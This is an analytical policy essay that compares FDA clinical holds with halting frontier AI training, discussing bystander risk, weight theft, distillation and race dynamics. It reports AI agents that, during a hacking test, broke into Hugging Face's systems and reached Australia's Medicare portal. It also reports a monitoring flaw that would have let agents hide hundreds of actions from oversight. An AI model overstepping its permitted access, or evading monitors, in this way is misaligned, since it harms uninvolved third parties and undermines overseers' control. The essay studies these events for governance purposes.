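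The exclusion fits AI imperfectly, though, because it concerns the application of knowledge, and a trained model is more than knowledge. A paper on aggression has no effect until somebody acts on it, but a model can take actions as soon as someone runs it with access to other computers. If it breaks into an outside company's systems during a test, the harm comes directly from the research rather than from applying its findings. A regulator could therefore keep the exclusion and still object to a dangerous test.

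Research law recognizes such outsiders to some extent. Both sets of rules require boards to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". But the criteria for approving a study mention only subjects, so no rule explicitly requires a board to weigh foreseeable dangers to outsiders beforehand. SACHRP recommended that boards weigh such dangers anyway, at least when they are direct, foreseeable and greater than the ordinary risks of daily life. The committee can only advise, so its recommendation did not change the law.

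### Two risks with different shapes

The two kinds of risk need different treatment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 40 people, each with an independent 5% chance of serious injury, while a training run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe that seriously injures a million people.

| | Drug trial | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| People who might be injured | 40, all of whom agreed | A million, none of whom agreed |
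| Expected injuries | 40 × 0.05 = 2 | 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 |
| Chance that nobody is injured | 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13% | 99.999% |

The training run has five times the expected injuries of the trial, but almost every such run would look safe. In the trial, the chance of at least one injury passes 50% by the 14th subject, so doctors will probably see a problem while they can still spare most of the others. A developer would need about 69,000 such runs before the chance of a catastrophe reached 50%, and the first catastrophe would injure all million people.

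A good safety record would therefore be weak evidence that training is safe. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 per run, the chance of 100 runs without one is 99.9%. If the risk is 100 times greater, the chance is still about 90%. A regulator that waits for injuries will learn almost nothing about the risk until a catastrophe happens.

The two groups also differ in whether they can consent. A doctor can explain the 5% risk to each of the 40 subjects, and anyone who finds it too high can decline to take part. Nobody can do this for the million people a catastrophe might harm, because who they are depends on how it unfolds. Even if a developer could ask everyone in a country, some would refuse, and the developer could not limit the risk to those who agreed.

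Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. In *Using, Risking, and Consent*, Walen (2020) argues that researchers use their subjects as a means to an end but endanger bystanders without using them, so they may more often put bystanders than subjects at substantial risk without consent. US rules put no specific limit on the risks to people outside a study and do not require their consent. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* reports that Holly Fernandez Lynch, a research ethicist, finds this hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of participants and bystanders.

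Walen's distinction is plausible, and it explains why AI developers might not need consent from everyone they put at risk. But a risk is not acceptable merely because its victims are bystanders, and somebody still has to judge whether the benefits justify it. Trial subjects make part of that judgement themselves by agreeing or refusing to take part. When the people at risk cannot do so, the case for a public authority to act for them is stronger. The lack of consent therefore makes the clinical hold a poorer model for AI, but it also makes some form of government oversight more necessary.

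The words "unreasonable and significant" are also harder to apply to a training run. In the trial, a 5% chance of serious injury is plainly significant to the person who faces it. If the million victims could come from anywhere among 8 billion people, the training run adds a risk of about 1 in 800 million for each person. If they all live in one known city, each faces a risk of 1 in 100,000. Both risks look small to an individual, so a regulator who applied the test person by person might find no significant risk, while one who added up the injuries would find a larger problem than in the trial.

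In a small trial, officials rarely have to choose between these methods because both give the same answer. Legislators writing an AI statute would have to choose, and some bills try to by setting thresholds for deaths or financial damage. Adding up the injuries is the better starting point, since ten injuries matter no less when nobody can predict who will suffer them. But the total does not show whether they happen all at once. A health service can treat two injured people but may collapse under a million, so a catastrophe can be worse than the same number of injuries spread over many years.

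Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what the people exposed to it get in return. The subject in a cancer trial may accept a 5% risk because the alternative is an untreated cancer. The benefits of a new AI model might be large, but they would go first to its developer and customers, and many of the possible victims might receive none. The estimate of the risk is also open to dispute. A developer that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million would calculate 0.1 expected injuries instead of ten, and no feasible number of training runs could show which estimate was right.

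### When medical research endangers outsiders

Medical research can also harm bystanders, so the contrast with AI can be overdrawn. Researchers in the Tuskegee study left men with syphilis untreated, and the disease spread to their families. SACHRP reports that from 1975 the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably contracted it as a result of the study. In later cases, regulators dealt with similar dangers before anyone outside the research was hurt.

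The clinical hold came closest to protecting the general public in 1997. Researchers in London had found that retroviruses in pig tissue could infect human cells in culture. Doctors hoped to transplant pig organs and cells into people, who might catch the viruses and spread them to others. Lisa Seachrist reported in BioWorld that the FDA put a clinical hold on all transplants from pigs and called a special committee to consider how to regulate them. According to *New Phase of Growth for Xenogeneic-Based Bioartificial Organs*, the viruses are part of every pig's genome, and the discovery hindered clinical work in the late 1990s.

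This looks much like the power some people want over AI. The FDA stopped a whole line of research because of a laboratory result, and the possible harms included the spread of a new infection. It could do this under a rule about human subjects because the transplant patient would be the first person infected. Protecting the patient would also protect the patient's family and everyone they later met.

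Frontier training has no equivalent of a trial subject. An AI system could help someone make a weapon without first injuring anyone during its development. An AI regulator therefore could not rely on a rule about subjects to protect the public indirectly, and would need a rule that explicitly covers the public.

*Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses and Xenotransplantation, 2021* (2021) reports that more than 200 people had received pig cells or tissue, or treatments that passed their blood through pig organs or cells, and none had caught the virus. This is reassuring about the virus, but it doesn't show that the hold was a mistake. If a regulator stops work because of a small chance of a catastrophe, the catastrophe usually won't happen, whether or not the decision was sensible. A regulator of AI training would regularly be criticized for stopping work unnecessarily, and hindsight would rarely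 settle whether the criticism was right.

Doctors have since found ways to continue with precautions. In *Xenotransplantion* (2022), an interview with four transplant surgeons, Bartley Griffith called the infection risk uncertain but "theoretically real". His programme monitored for infection, took precautions against contact and let the patient's intimate contacts opt out, which very few did. The opt-out is a form of consent for bystanders, and it works because a patient's closest contacts are few and easy to find.

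The FDA was more cautious about tissue from apes and monkeys. In 1999 it issued guidance that sponsors should not submit trials of such transplants until scientists knew enough about the risks, chiefly infection. BioCentury's *Xenotransplant safety* (1999) described this as effectively a hold. In practice, the agency closed a line of research by asking sponsors not to apply, instead of stopping trials one at a time. This approach depends on the permit requirement, which gives companies a reason to follow the regulator's guidance.

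Gene therapy raises a smaller version of the same problem. Patients can shed some of the modified virus that carried the gene, which may expose family members and health workers to it. Kimmelman gives the example of a worker who pricks a finger while handling a common type of carrier virus, which could confuse later HIV test results. Some workers had been exposed in this way to viruses from gene therapy research, but he knew of no major harm to a bystander in 20 years of trials.

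Institutional biosafety committees at hospitals and universities already review research on genetically modified organisms and hazardous biological agents, and consider the safety of workers, the public and the environment. Kimmelman points out that these committees do not weigh a study's risks against its benefits, or decide whether researchers should warn bystanders. He also doubts that ethics boards could take on all of this work without more money and staff, because the extra load might weaken their protection of subjects.

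In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. A Zika trial proposed in 2016 worried the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) because scientists knew little about the disease and volunteers might pass the virus on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. Seema Shah, a bioethicist, chaired a panel that considered whether the trial could be ethical, and the NIH put it on hold. The NIH made this decision as a research funder, and it was not an FDA clinical hold.

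The experience led to *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018), which argues that existing oversight deals poorly with bystanders. "No one is on the hook" for the problem, Shah told UW Medicine. Her group proposed that funders watch for two kinds of research: studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and studies whose risks are contentious and whose value to society is highly uncertain. If a study fit both descriptions, a small group of outside experts would publish an opinion on whether it was worth doing and what precautions it needed.

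Frontier training would arguably meet both conditions. But the proposal gives the leading role to funding agencies, which can refuse to pay for a trial. A frontier developer's investors have less reason to protect outsiders and may lose money if training stops. The expert review could carry over to AI, but a government would have to enforce it.

The 2014 funding pause on gain-of-function research shows the same difficulty more clearly. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government withheld new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such work, with or without federal money, to pause voluntarily. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone might misuse the published methods.

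These experiments resemble frontier training more closely than a drug trial does. They have no enrolled subjects, the people at risk could be anywhere, and the research itself creates the hazard. A clinical hold could not stop them because nobody was giving an experimental drug to people, so there was no IND to suspend. The government instead relied on being their main funder, and it could only ask privately funded researchers to comply. It is not the main funder of frontier developers.

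### The incidents of 2026

Researchers who run challenge trials can greatly reduce the danger to outsiders by keeping infected volunteers in a closed ward until they are no longer contagious, as *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains. AI developers use isolated computer systems for a similar purpose when they test what a model can do, but this isolation failed badly in the summer of 2026.

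Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published its account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and temporarily paused some of its training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported that about 700 agents had taken part. The immediate victim was Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be part of the test.

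In June, AI agents had also reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reaching a portal does not by itself hurt a patient, so the incident is better evidence of danger than of injury. It does show that the bystanders at risk might include people with records in a public insurance scheme, who did not volunteer for AI research and most of whom would have no way of knowing it was going on.

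These incidents weaken the contrast with drug trials in one important respect. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim and happened during the research, before anyone applied the results. Under SACHRP's test of causal proximity, it is much closer to a virus that a trial subject passes to a relative than to a distant effect on public policy. A regulator would not need to predict how AI will change society before objecting to a test that was likely to cause another such attack.

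Hugging Face could be identified as a victim only after the attack, so before the test OpenAI could not have listed the company as at risk, asked for its consent or arranged for someone to watch its systems. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In a drug trial, the sponsor already knows who took the drug, and the doctor looking after a patient is supposed to tell the sponsor about a serious injury. An AI regulator would need outside organisations to report attacks to it, and developers to keep records good enough to trace an attack back to a particular test.

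The incidents also provide little evidence about the rarer and larger risks in the numerical example. A break-in at one company shows that isolation can fail, but investigators cannot use it to determine whether the chance of a million injuries is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. The incidents do make it easier to defend a narrower rule that would let a regulator stop work that posed a serious and direct risk to outsiders. That rule would have to cover testing as well as training to prevent another Hugging Face attack, because the agents broke in during a test.

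## What remains after a stop: a shelved drug and a saved model

A rule meant to protect bystanders would work only if halting made the dangerous thing safe. A clinical hold comes close to doing this, at least for people who have not yet received the drug.

A halted training run leaves checkpoints, each a working model that the developer can run immediately or train further once the order lapses. A thief can do either without waiting. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with drugs that fail before launch, which sit on the "shelf" with little risk that anyone will seize them for other uses. For AI models, they see little besides strong intellectual property and cybersecurity protections to prevent unsafe use by others, who might steal the weights or develop a similar model. Preventing misuse depends mostly on security because, they add, intellectual property law in most regulated markets deals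 with people who copy a product for profit, not with people who want to misuse it.

Part of the difference is quantity. A thief who steals a batch of an experimental drug has only that batch and must give it to people one at a time, but one who steals a checkpoint can copy it without limit. In this respect a checkpoint is more like a frozen virus sample, which a laboratory can multiply from a single vial.

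Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a government should require approval for some activities that precede deployment, such as running a large training run or operating a data centre that trains and stores regulated models. Licensing the data centre would regulate storage, which clinical holds hardly need to do.

### Five activities a government could stop

The drug endangers people when they take it, so the FDA can deal with most of the danger in one order. An AI regulator would have to choose which of at least five activities to stop: training, evaluation (testing what a model can do), internal use, outside release and storage.

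| Activity | Risk that a stop removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model gains no new skills from further training | Existing checkpoints keep their skills, and new tools can extend them |
| Evaluation | The model cannot attack outsiders during a test | Nobody learns what the model can do |
| Internal use | The model cannot misuse its access to company systems or speed up work on its successor | Thieves can still take the weights, and customers can still use released versions |
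| Outside release | New users cannot misuse the model | Internal use continues, and weights already published stay public |
| Storage | Nobody can run or steal the copies that the developer destroys | Hidden copies, imitations and the knowledge of how to train another model survive |

A stop to outside release works only for some models. The developer can switch off a model that customers reach through its servers, but if it has published the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that such users can also remove the model's safety constraints, a practice known as "abliteration". No order to the developer can recall those copies, whereas a drug company can at least ask doctors and pharmacies to return unused stock.

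### The model already in the building

A halt limited to training can leave a company's best model in daily use. Suppose a regulator halts a planned 90-day training run on day 60. The checkpoint saved that day may already be more capable than anything the company has released. If the order covers only training, engineers can start using that checkpoint the next day to write code and design experiments for the next model. They might even use it more than they would have without the halt, because the processors that were training it are now free to run it.

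Clinical holds have no rule for a product that can help its maker design the next one, because a drug can't do that. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. If a model can do much of this research, a training halt slows development less than it seems to, because the developer can use the model to prepare a successor during the halt and start training it as soon as the order ends.

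Internal use also differs from public use in ways that can make it more dangerous. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how companies configure internal models differently, give them privileged access to company systems and use them for high-stakes work. Public scrutiny often leads companies to fix visible problems in a released product, but outsiders rarely see problems with an internal one.

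A company's internal monitoring can also fail. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, found several vulnerabilities at OpenAI. One would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The finding is evidence of a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that any agent exploited the weakness.

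Rules on internal use are still limited, though less so than before. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* said that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" for highly advanced systems. It also found that the term "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. Existing texts may therefore give regulators more room to act than the usual picture of deployment as a product launch suggests. By 2026, Charnock and colleagues could point to new rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to make private periodic reports.

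Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose information about their internal models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A regulator would need much the same information to decide what a halt should cover, because a checkpoint that summarises meetings poses a different risk from one that can change the code of the system that monitors it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes in its definition of systemic risk severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the company's most advanced models. But its assessment process is narrower. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A regulator that relied on this process could miss other dangers from internal use.

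An AI regulator could extend the halt to internal use, as OpenAI did in its own September 2026 pause, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. This would make the halt more like a clinical hold, but a complete ban could do harm, because a company may be using the model to find flaws in its own security or to monitor other models. The regulator could permit named defensive uses, much as the FDA can let patients who depend on a held drug keep taking it, though a developer would have an incentive to describe much of its work as defensive.

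### Theft of a stored model

A halted model's file remains valuable even if nobody runs it. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An intruder could copy it in about 53 minutes at one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same copy would take 37 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Such limits are easier to impose on a halted model because it has no customers to serve.

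Many safeguards would not protect a stolen model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, explains that restrictions on content and use are often built into the weights or closely connected parts of the model. Anyone who obtained the weights could remove these restrictions and redistribute the model at scale. Other safeguards, such as account bans and the monitoring of customers' requests, run on the developer's servers and would not apply to a stolen copy.

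The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct attack methods at 38 in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can defend itself only against amateurs. Level 3 covers organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 covers a state that has made the company a priority target.

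The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice a theft that leaves the original file in place, and one that does notice may not disclose it. The report also says security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but others, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

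Since 2024, work on the highest security level has moved from describing it to specifying its requirements. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence and enclosures that block radio signals. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI models will increasingly help less-resourced attackers. These documents are plans and give little information about how well any company protects its weights now.

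Allegations about security at OpenAI show why a regulator could not assume that a model was safe just because its developer had stopped training it. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested a man who was then an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, from unnamed sources, that staff had complained about lax controls since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. One source said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. The charge against the engineer is an allegation, and it concerns a recording device, not stolen weights.

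A halt could even attract thieves. If the public order described a model's exceptional hacking skill, they would know which file was worth stealing. But a developer can protect an unused checkpoint much better than one in service. A company running a large model has to load the weights onto many machines and give some staff and software access to them. If nobody is running the model, the company can encrypt the weights and disconnect the copy from the network. A halt that required both steps would be much closer to shelving a drug.

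### Imitation through a model's answers

Developers can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In the earlier example, a developer used distillation to make a smaller version of its own model. A competitor can also use distillation, by prompting the developer's model and training its own on the answers, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The copy is approximate, and the competitor still needs a starting model and the computing power to train it.

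Toner described Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. That averages fewer than 700 interactions per account, so many may have looked like ordinary heavy users. By September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and said that distillation had significantly shortened development and reduced its cost.

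The imitation may also lack the original's protections. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of someone who distils a model's hacking skills and uses the copy for attacks the original would have refused to help with. A copy made only from harmless programming answers might still learn skills useful for attacks.

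These accounts come from companies that compete with the alleged imitators and from agencies of a government that regards China as a rival. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Such a broad claim deserves caution, but the method itself clearly works. Anthropic says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

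Imitators need access to a model's answers. If the halted checkpoint has never left the company, outsiders can't query it unless they break in or an employee helps them. A training halt would therefore leave that checkpoint fairly safe from imitation, but it wouldn't protect the company's released models, which customers could still query.

Technical defences can make imitation harder. OpenAI hides the reasoning its models produce before answering, which is especially valuable as training data, and tested whether attackers could recover it. On average, attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, but only 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was internal and covered one kind of extraction. Imitators can still train on the final answers that customers receive.

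### Why a saved model makes a halt easier to reverse

Saved weights give AI regulators an advantage over the FDA, because a developer that stops training can restart from the last checkpoint. Restarting requires more than the weights, such as the program's place in the training data and the running averages it uses to set the size of each adjustment, but developers routinely save these too. The model is unchanged after a halt of a month or a year.

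A clinical trial cannot resume so neatly. Patients who miss doses during a hold cannot go back and take them on the right day. Some will switch treatments or stop coming to the clinic. If 60 of the 200 subjects in a hypothetical trial left during a hold, the margin of error on the main result would grow by about 20%, since √(200 ÷ 140) ≈ 1.20. If the sickest patients are the most likely to leave, the result may also be biased, and a larger sample alone will not correct that. Delay can also harm patients, as the chief executive of Regenxbio argued about boys with Hunter syndrome.

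The direct cost of a training halt is mostly the cost of idle machines. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer uses 100,000 processors that cost $2.50 an hour each, and a halt leaves them idle for 30 days:

100,000 × $2.50 × 24 × 30 = $180 million.

If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop also destroys at most an hour's work, or $250,000 worth of computing. These are large sums for most companies, but a developer that can afford 100,000 processors could probably bear them.

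The real loss could be smaller, because the processors could do other work. If that work was worth 70% as much as the training, the net cost would fall to $54 million. The effect on safety, however, would depend on the work. The developer might use the processors to answer customers' questions with an older model, which would add little risk. If it used them to run thousands of copies of the halted checkpoint on AI research, it would recover its costs but defeat much of the purpose of the halt. It might also move them to another training run, unless the order covered that run too.

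The $180 million estimate leaves out salaries, postponed revenue and any advantage the developer loses to competitors, which could matter far more than idle processors. It also leaves out people who would have benefited from the model sooner. On that estimate, a halt would break even if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.18 percentage points. A halt that left the same model in internal use might not reduce the risk that much.

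Regulators have more reason to act early when they can reverse a stop. This is true of clinical holds, and a halt to AI training could be lifted with less permanent damage to the research than a clinical hold. A mistaken decision to let work continue may be harder to correct, because neither the developer nor the regulator can retrieve weights that someone has stolen or published.

### Deletion

The strictest remedy is to make the developer destroy the weights. The rough counterpart in drug law is termination, after which the sponsor must recall or dispose of its unused drug. But the sponsor can usually manufacture the same molecule again, and the evidence about its effects survives in patients' records. A developer that deletes every checkpoint would have to repeat the training, and would probably get a slightly different model, because small differences in how thousands of chips carry out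 and combine their calculations change the final weights.

Deletion would therefore destroy evidence. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, investigators might want to rerun the same model with different instructions to find out what led it to attack. They could compare checkpoints from day 40 and day 50 of a run to see when a hacking skill appeared. Outside evaluators could also check whether the developer had reported its test scores honestly. Logs would show what the model did during the incident, but investigators couldn't use them to test what it would have done under other conditions.

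Deleting a model would also prevent safety researchers from studying it. If the model had learned to deceive its testers, researchers would want to find out how it did so and test methods for detecting or correcting the behaviour. They could train a smaller model to behave similarly, but it might work differently inside. This is an argument for keeping at least one copy, and some bills would require developers to preserve weights.

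A regulator would also struggle to confirm that a developer had deleted everything. If the developer registers each checkpoint with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, an inspector can check that a particular file is the registered model and then watch an engineer erase it. But no inspection can prove that no other copy exists in a backup, at a cloud company or with a thief. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a search for the registered hash would miss a nearly identical model.

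The *Security* talk says that researchers still sometimes keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though its speaker expects companies increasingly to confine weights to data centres. OpenAI's framework describes encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs of access to unreleased weights. An inspector could use such logs to trace authorised copies, but they would not show an employee who had bypassed the system.

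Deletion would also leave the developer's knowledge intact. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the techniques for building better models, unlike weights, generally aren't stored in one digital file but are spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's expertise. Someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation. A company that deleted its model could use what it had learned to build another, perhaps with less computation.

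For most halts, locked storage would be a better remedy than deletion. The developer would register every known copy, destroy all but one or two and keep those encrypted and offline. The regulator and the developer could each hold part of the key, so neither could decrypt the model alone. Evaluators could study the model in an isolated facility, and the developer could resume training from the same checkpoint if the regulator lifted the halt. The regulator would still have to trust the register of copies, as it would with deletion, but it would not have to destroy the evidence before knowing whether the halt was justified. Deletion would make more sense where the remaining copies were likely to be stolen and investigators had already learned what they needed from them.

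## Rival developers and foreign jurisdictions

Locked storage can secure one developer's model, but other companies may still be training similar ones. Clinical holds rarely face this problem, because a competitor's trial doesn't endanger patients in the halted trial. A training halt is supposed to protect the public, so it could achieve little, or even do harm, if the dangerous work moves to a developer the order doesn't cover, a shift called displacement.

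### When a halt makes things worse

A halt lowers the total risk of a catastrophe if

fall in the halted developer's risk > *d* × *p*.

Here *p* is the chance that a rival's training run leads to a catastrophe, and *d* is the chance that the halt causes the rival to carry out that run.

Suppose a developer's run has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a halt would cut this to 0.5%. (Some risk would remain because the developer would still have its checkpoints.) If a less careful rival's run has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the halt lowers the total risk only if *d* is below one half. At *d* = 20%, the rival adds 0.6 percentage points, which shrinks the halt's 1.5-point reduction to 0.9. At *d* = 80%, the rival adds 2.4 points and the total risk rises by 0.9.

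The numbers are invented, but the definition of *d* separates two objections that are often confused. The first is that halting an American developer achieves too little because a Chinese company will build the same thing anyway. In that case the halt doesn't cause the Chinese company's run, so *d* is close to zero. The halt still gains nearly 1.5 points, although the rival's 3% remains. The second objection, displacement, is that the halt backfires by causing the rival's run. Critics sometimes raise both objections to the same run, although they contradict each other.

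In an intermediate case, the halt makes a rival rush a run it would have done anyway. If that run would carry a 2% risk next year, after more safety work, but carries a 3% risk when rushed now, the halt adds one percentage point of risk.

A halt could lead to a rival's run if customers and investors move to the rival and pay for a bigger model. Researchers might also leave the halted company, the company might rent out its idle processors, or the rival might see a chance to take the lead. But the largest developers tend to use nearly all the processors they can get, and it is hard to start another giant run at a few weeks' notice. Any estimate of *d* would be a guess, but it is probably low for a short halt and higher for a long one.

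The formula also treats each run's risk as independent. If three developers each have an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.9%, and halting one of them lowers it to 4.4%. But if all three use the same training method, and that method has a 2% chance of putting a dangerous flaw in every model, the total risk is 2% even after one developer halts, because either of the others would produce the same flaw. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

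Rivals may also learn caution from a halt. If a regulator explains why it stopped one run, and a rival that was going to train anyway fixes the same fault, the rival's risk might fall from 3% to 2.5%. The summer of 2026 offers some evidence of this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its own model training. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and cited the attack as one of two reasons to slow the whole industry. He did not publicly treat OpenAI's pause as an opening for Anthropic. But it was the attack that persuaded him, and he might have reached the same view if OpenAI had kept training.

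### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a well-known mathematical model of this kind of competition. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

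A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the extra danger costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

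*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the danger disappears, while with five teams it falls to 60%.

More competitors and more enmity make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. The surprise is that information does too. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

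| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows where the others stand, a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. A regulator that published a halted AI system's test scores could give rivals this knowledge. The halt order might also usefully warn them about a hazard, but the race model does not account for that kind of information.

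As an exception to the rule about the number of teams, extra teams make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

The paper's model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose there are two teams, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and a government can force only one of them to keep its safety at 0.9. The other team's best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.75, because it can now win without taking as much risk. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%, so the public is much safer even though the rule covers only one competitor. The regulated team has good reason to complain, since its chance of winning drops from 50% to 36%.

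This result depends on the other team understanding the danger. Suppose instead that the other team takes no precautions, regardless of what the cautious team does. Without regulation, the cautious team would choose a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster would be 93%. If the government forces the cautious team to raise its safety level to 0.9, that team almost never wins, and the chance of disaster rises above 99%. Displacement is therefore a strong objection if the nearest rival ignores the danger, but a weak one if the rival cuts corners only because it feels competitive pressure.

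The model assumes a single race with one prize, in which teams choose their level of safety once and cannot buy more capability or sign an agreement. Real developers release a series of AI systems and can change course after each one. They also don't know how dangerous their shortcuts are, whereas teams in the model know the exact odds. The model is therefore better as a guide to which conditions matter than as a source of numbers.

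### How much of its lead a developer can spend

The length of a halt also matters. If the leading developer is five months ahead and its rivals keep to the same pace, a two-month halt leaves it three months ahead, while an eight-month halt leaves it three months behind. The halt delays the arrival of a more dangerous model until the lead runs out, after which a rival decides how carefully to build it.

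Commentators in September 2026 thought the leading developers were close to each other and well ahead of everyone else. In the blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. He described China as too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Anthropic was winning the race. These judgements are based on things like revenue and benchmark scores, which are weak evidence about secret models. If they are roughly right, the rival most likely to take over from a halted American developer is another American one, which the same law could stop.

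Followers' progress also depends partly on the leader. If the leader stops producing better models, rivals that rely on distillation have less to copy. The leader may also prompt rivals to move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. If so, halting the leader would relieve some of the pressure on everyone else, as in the two-team example.

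Anthropic's policy on pausing shows how one developer weighs these considerations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment didn't depend on what anyone else did.

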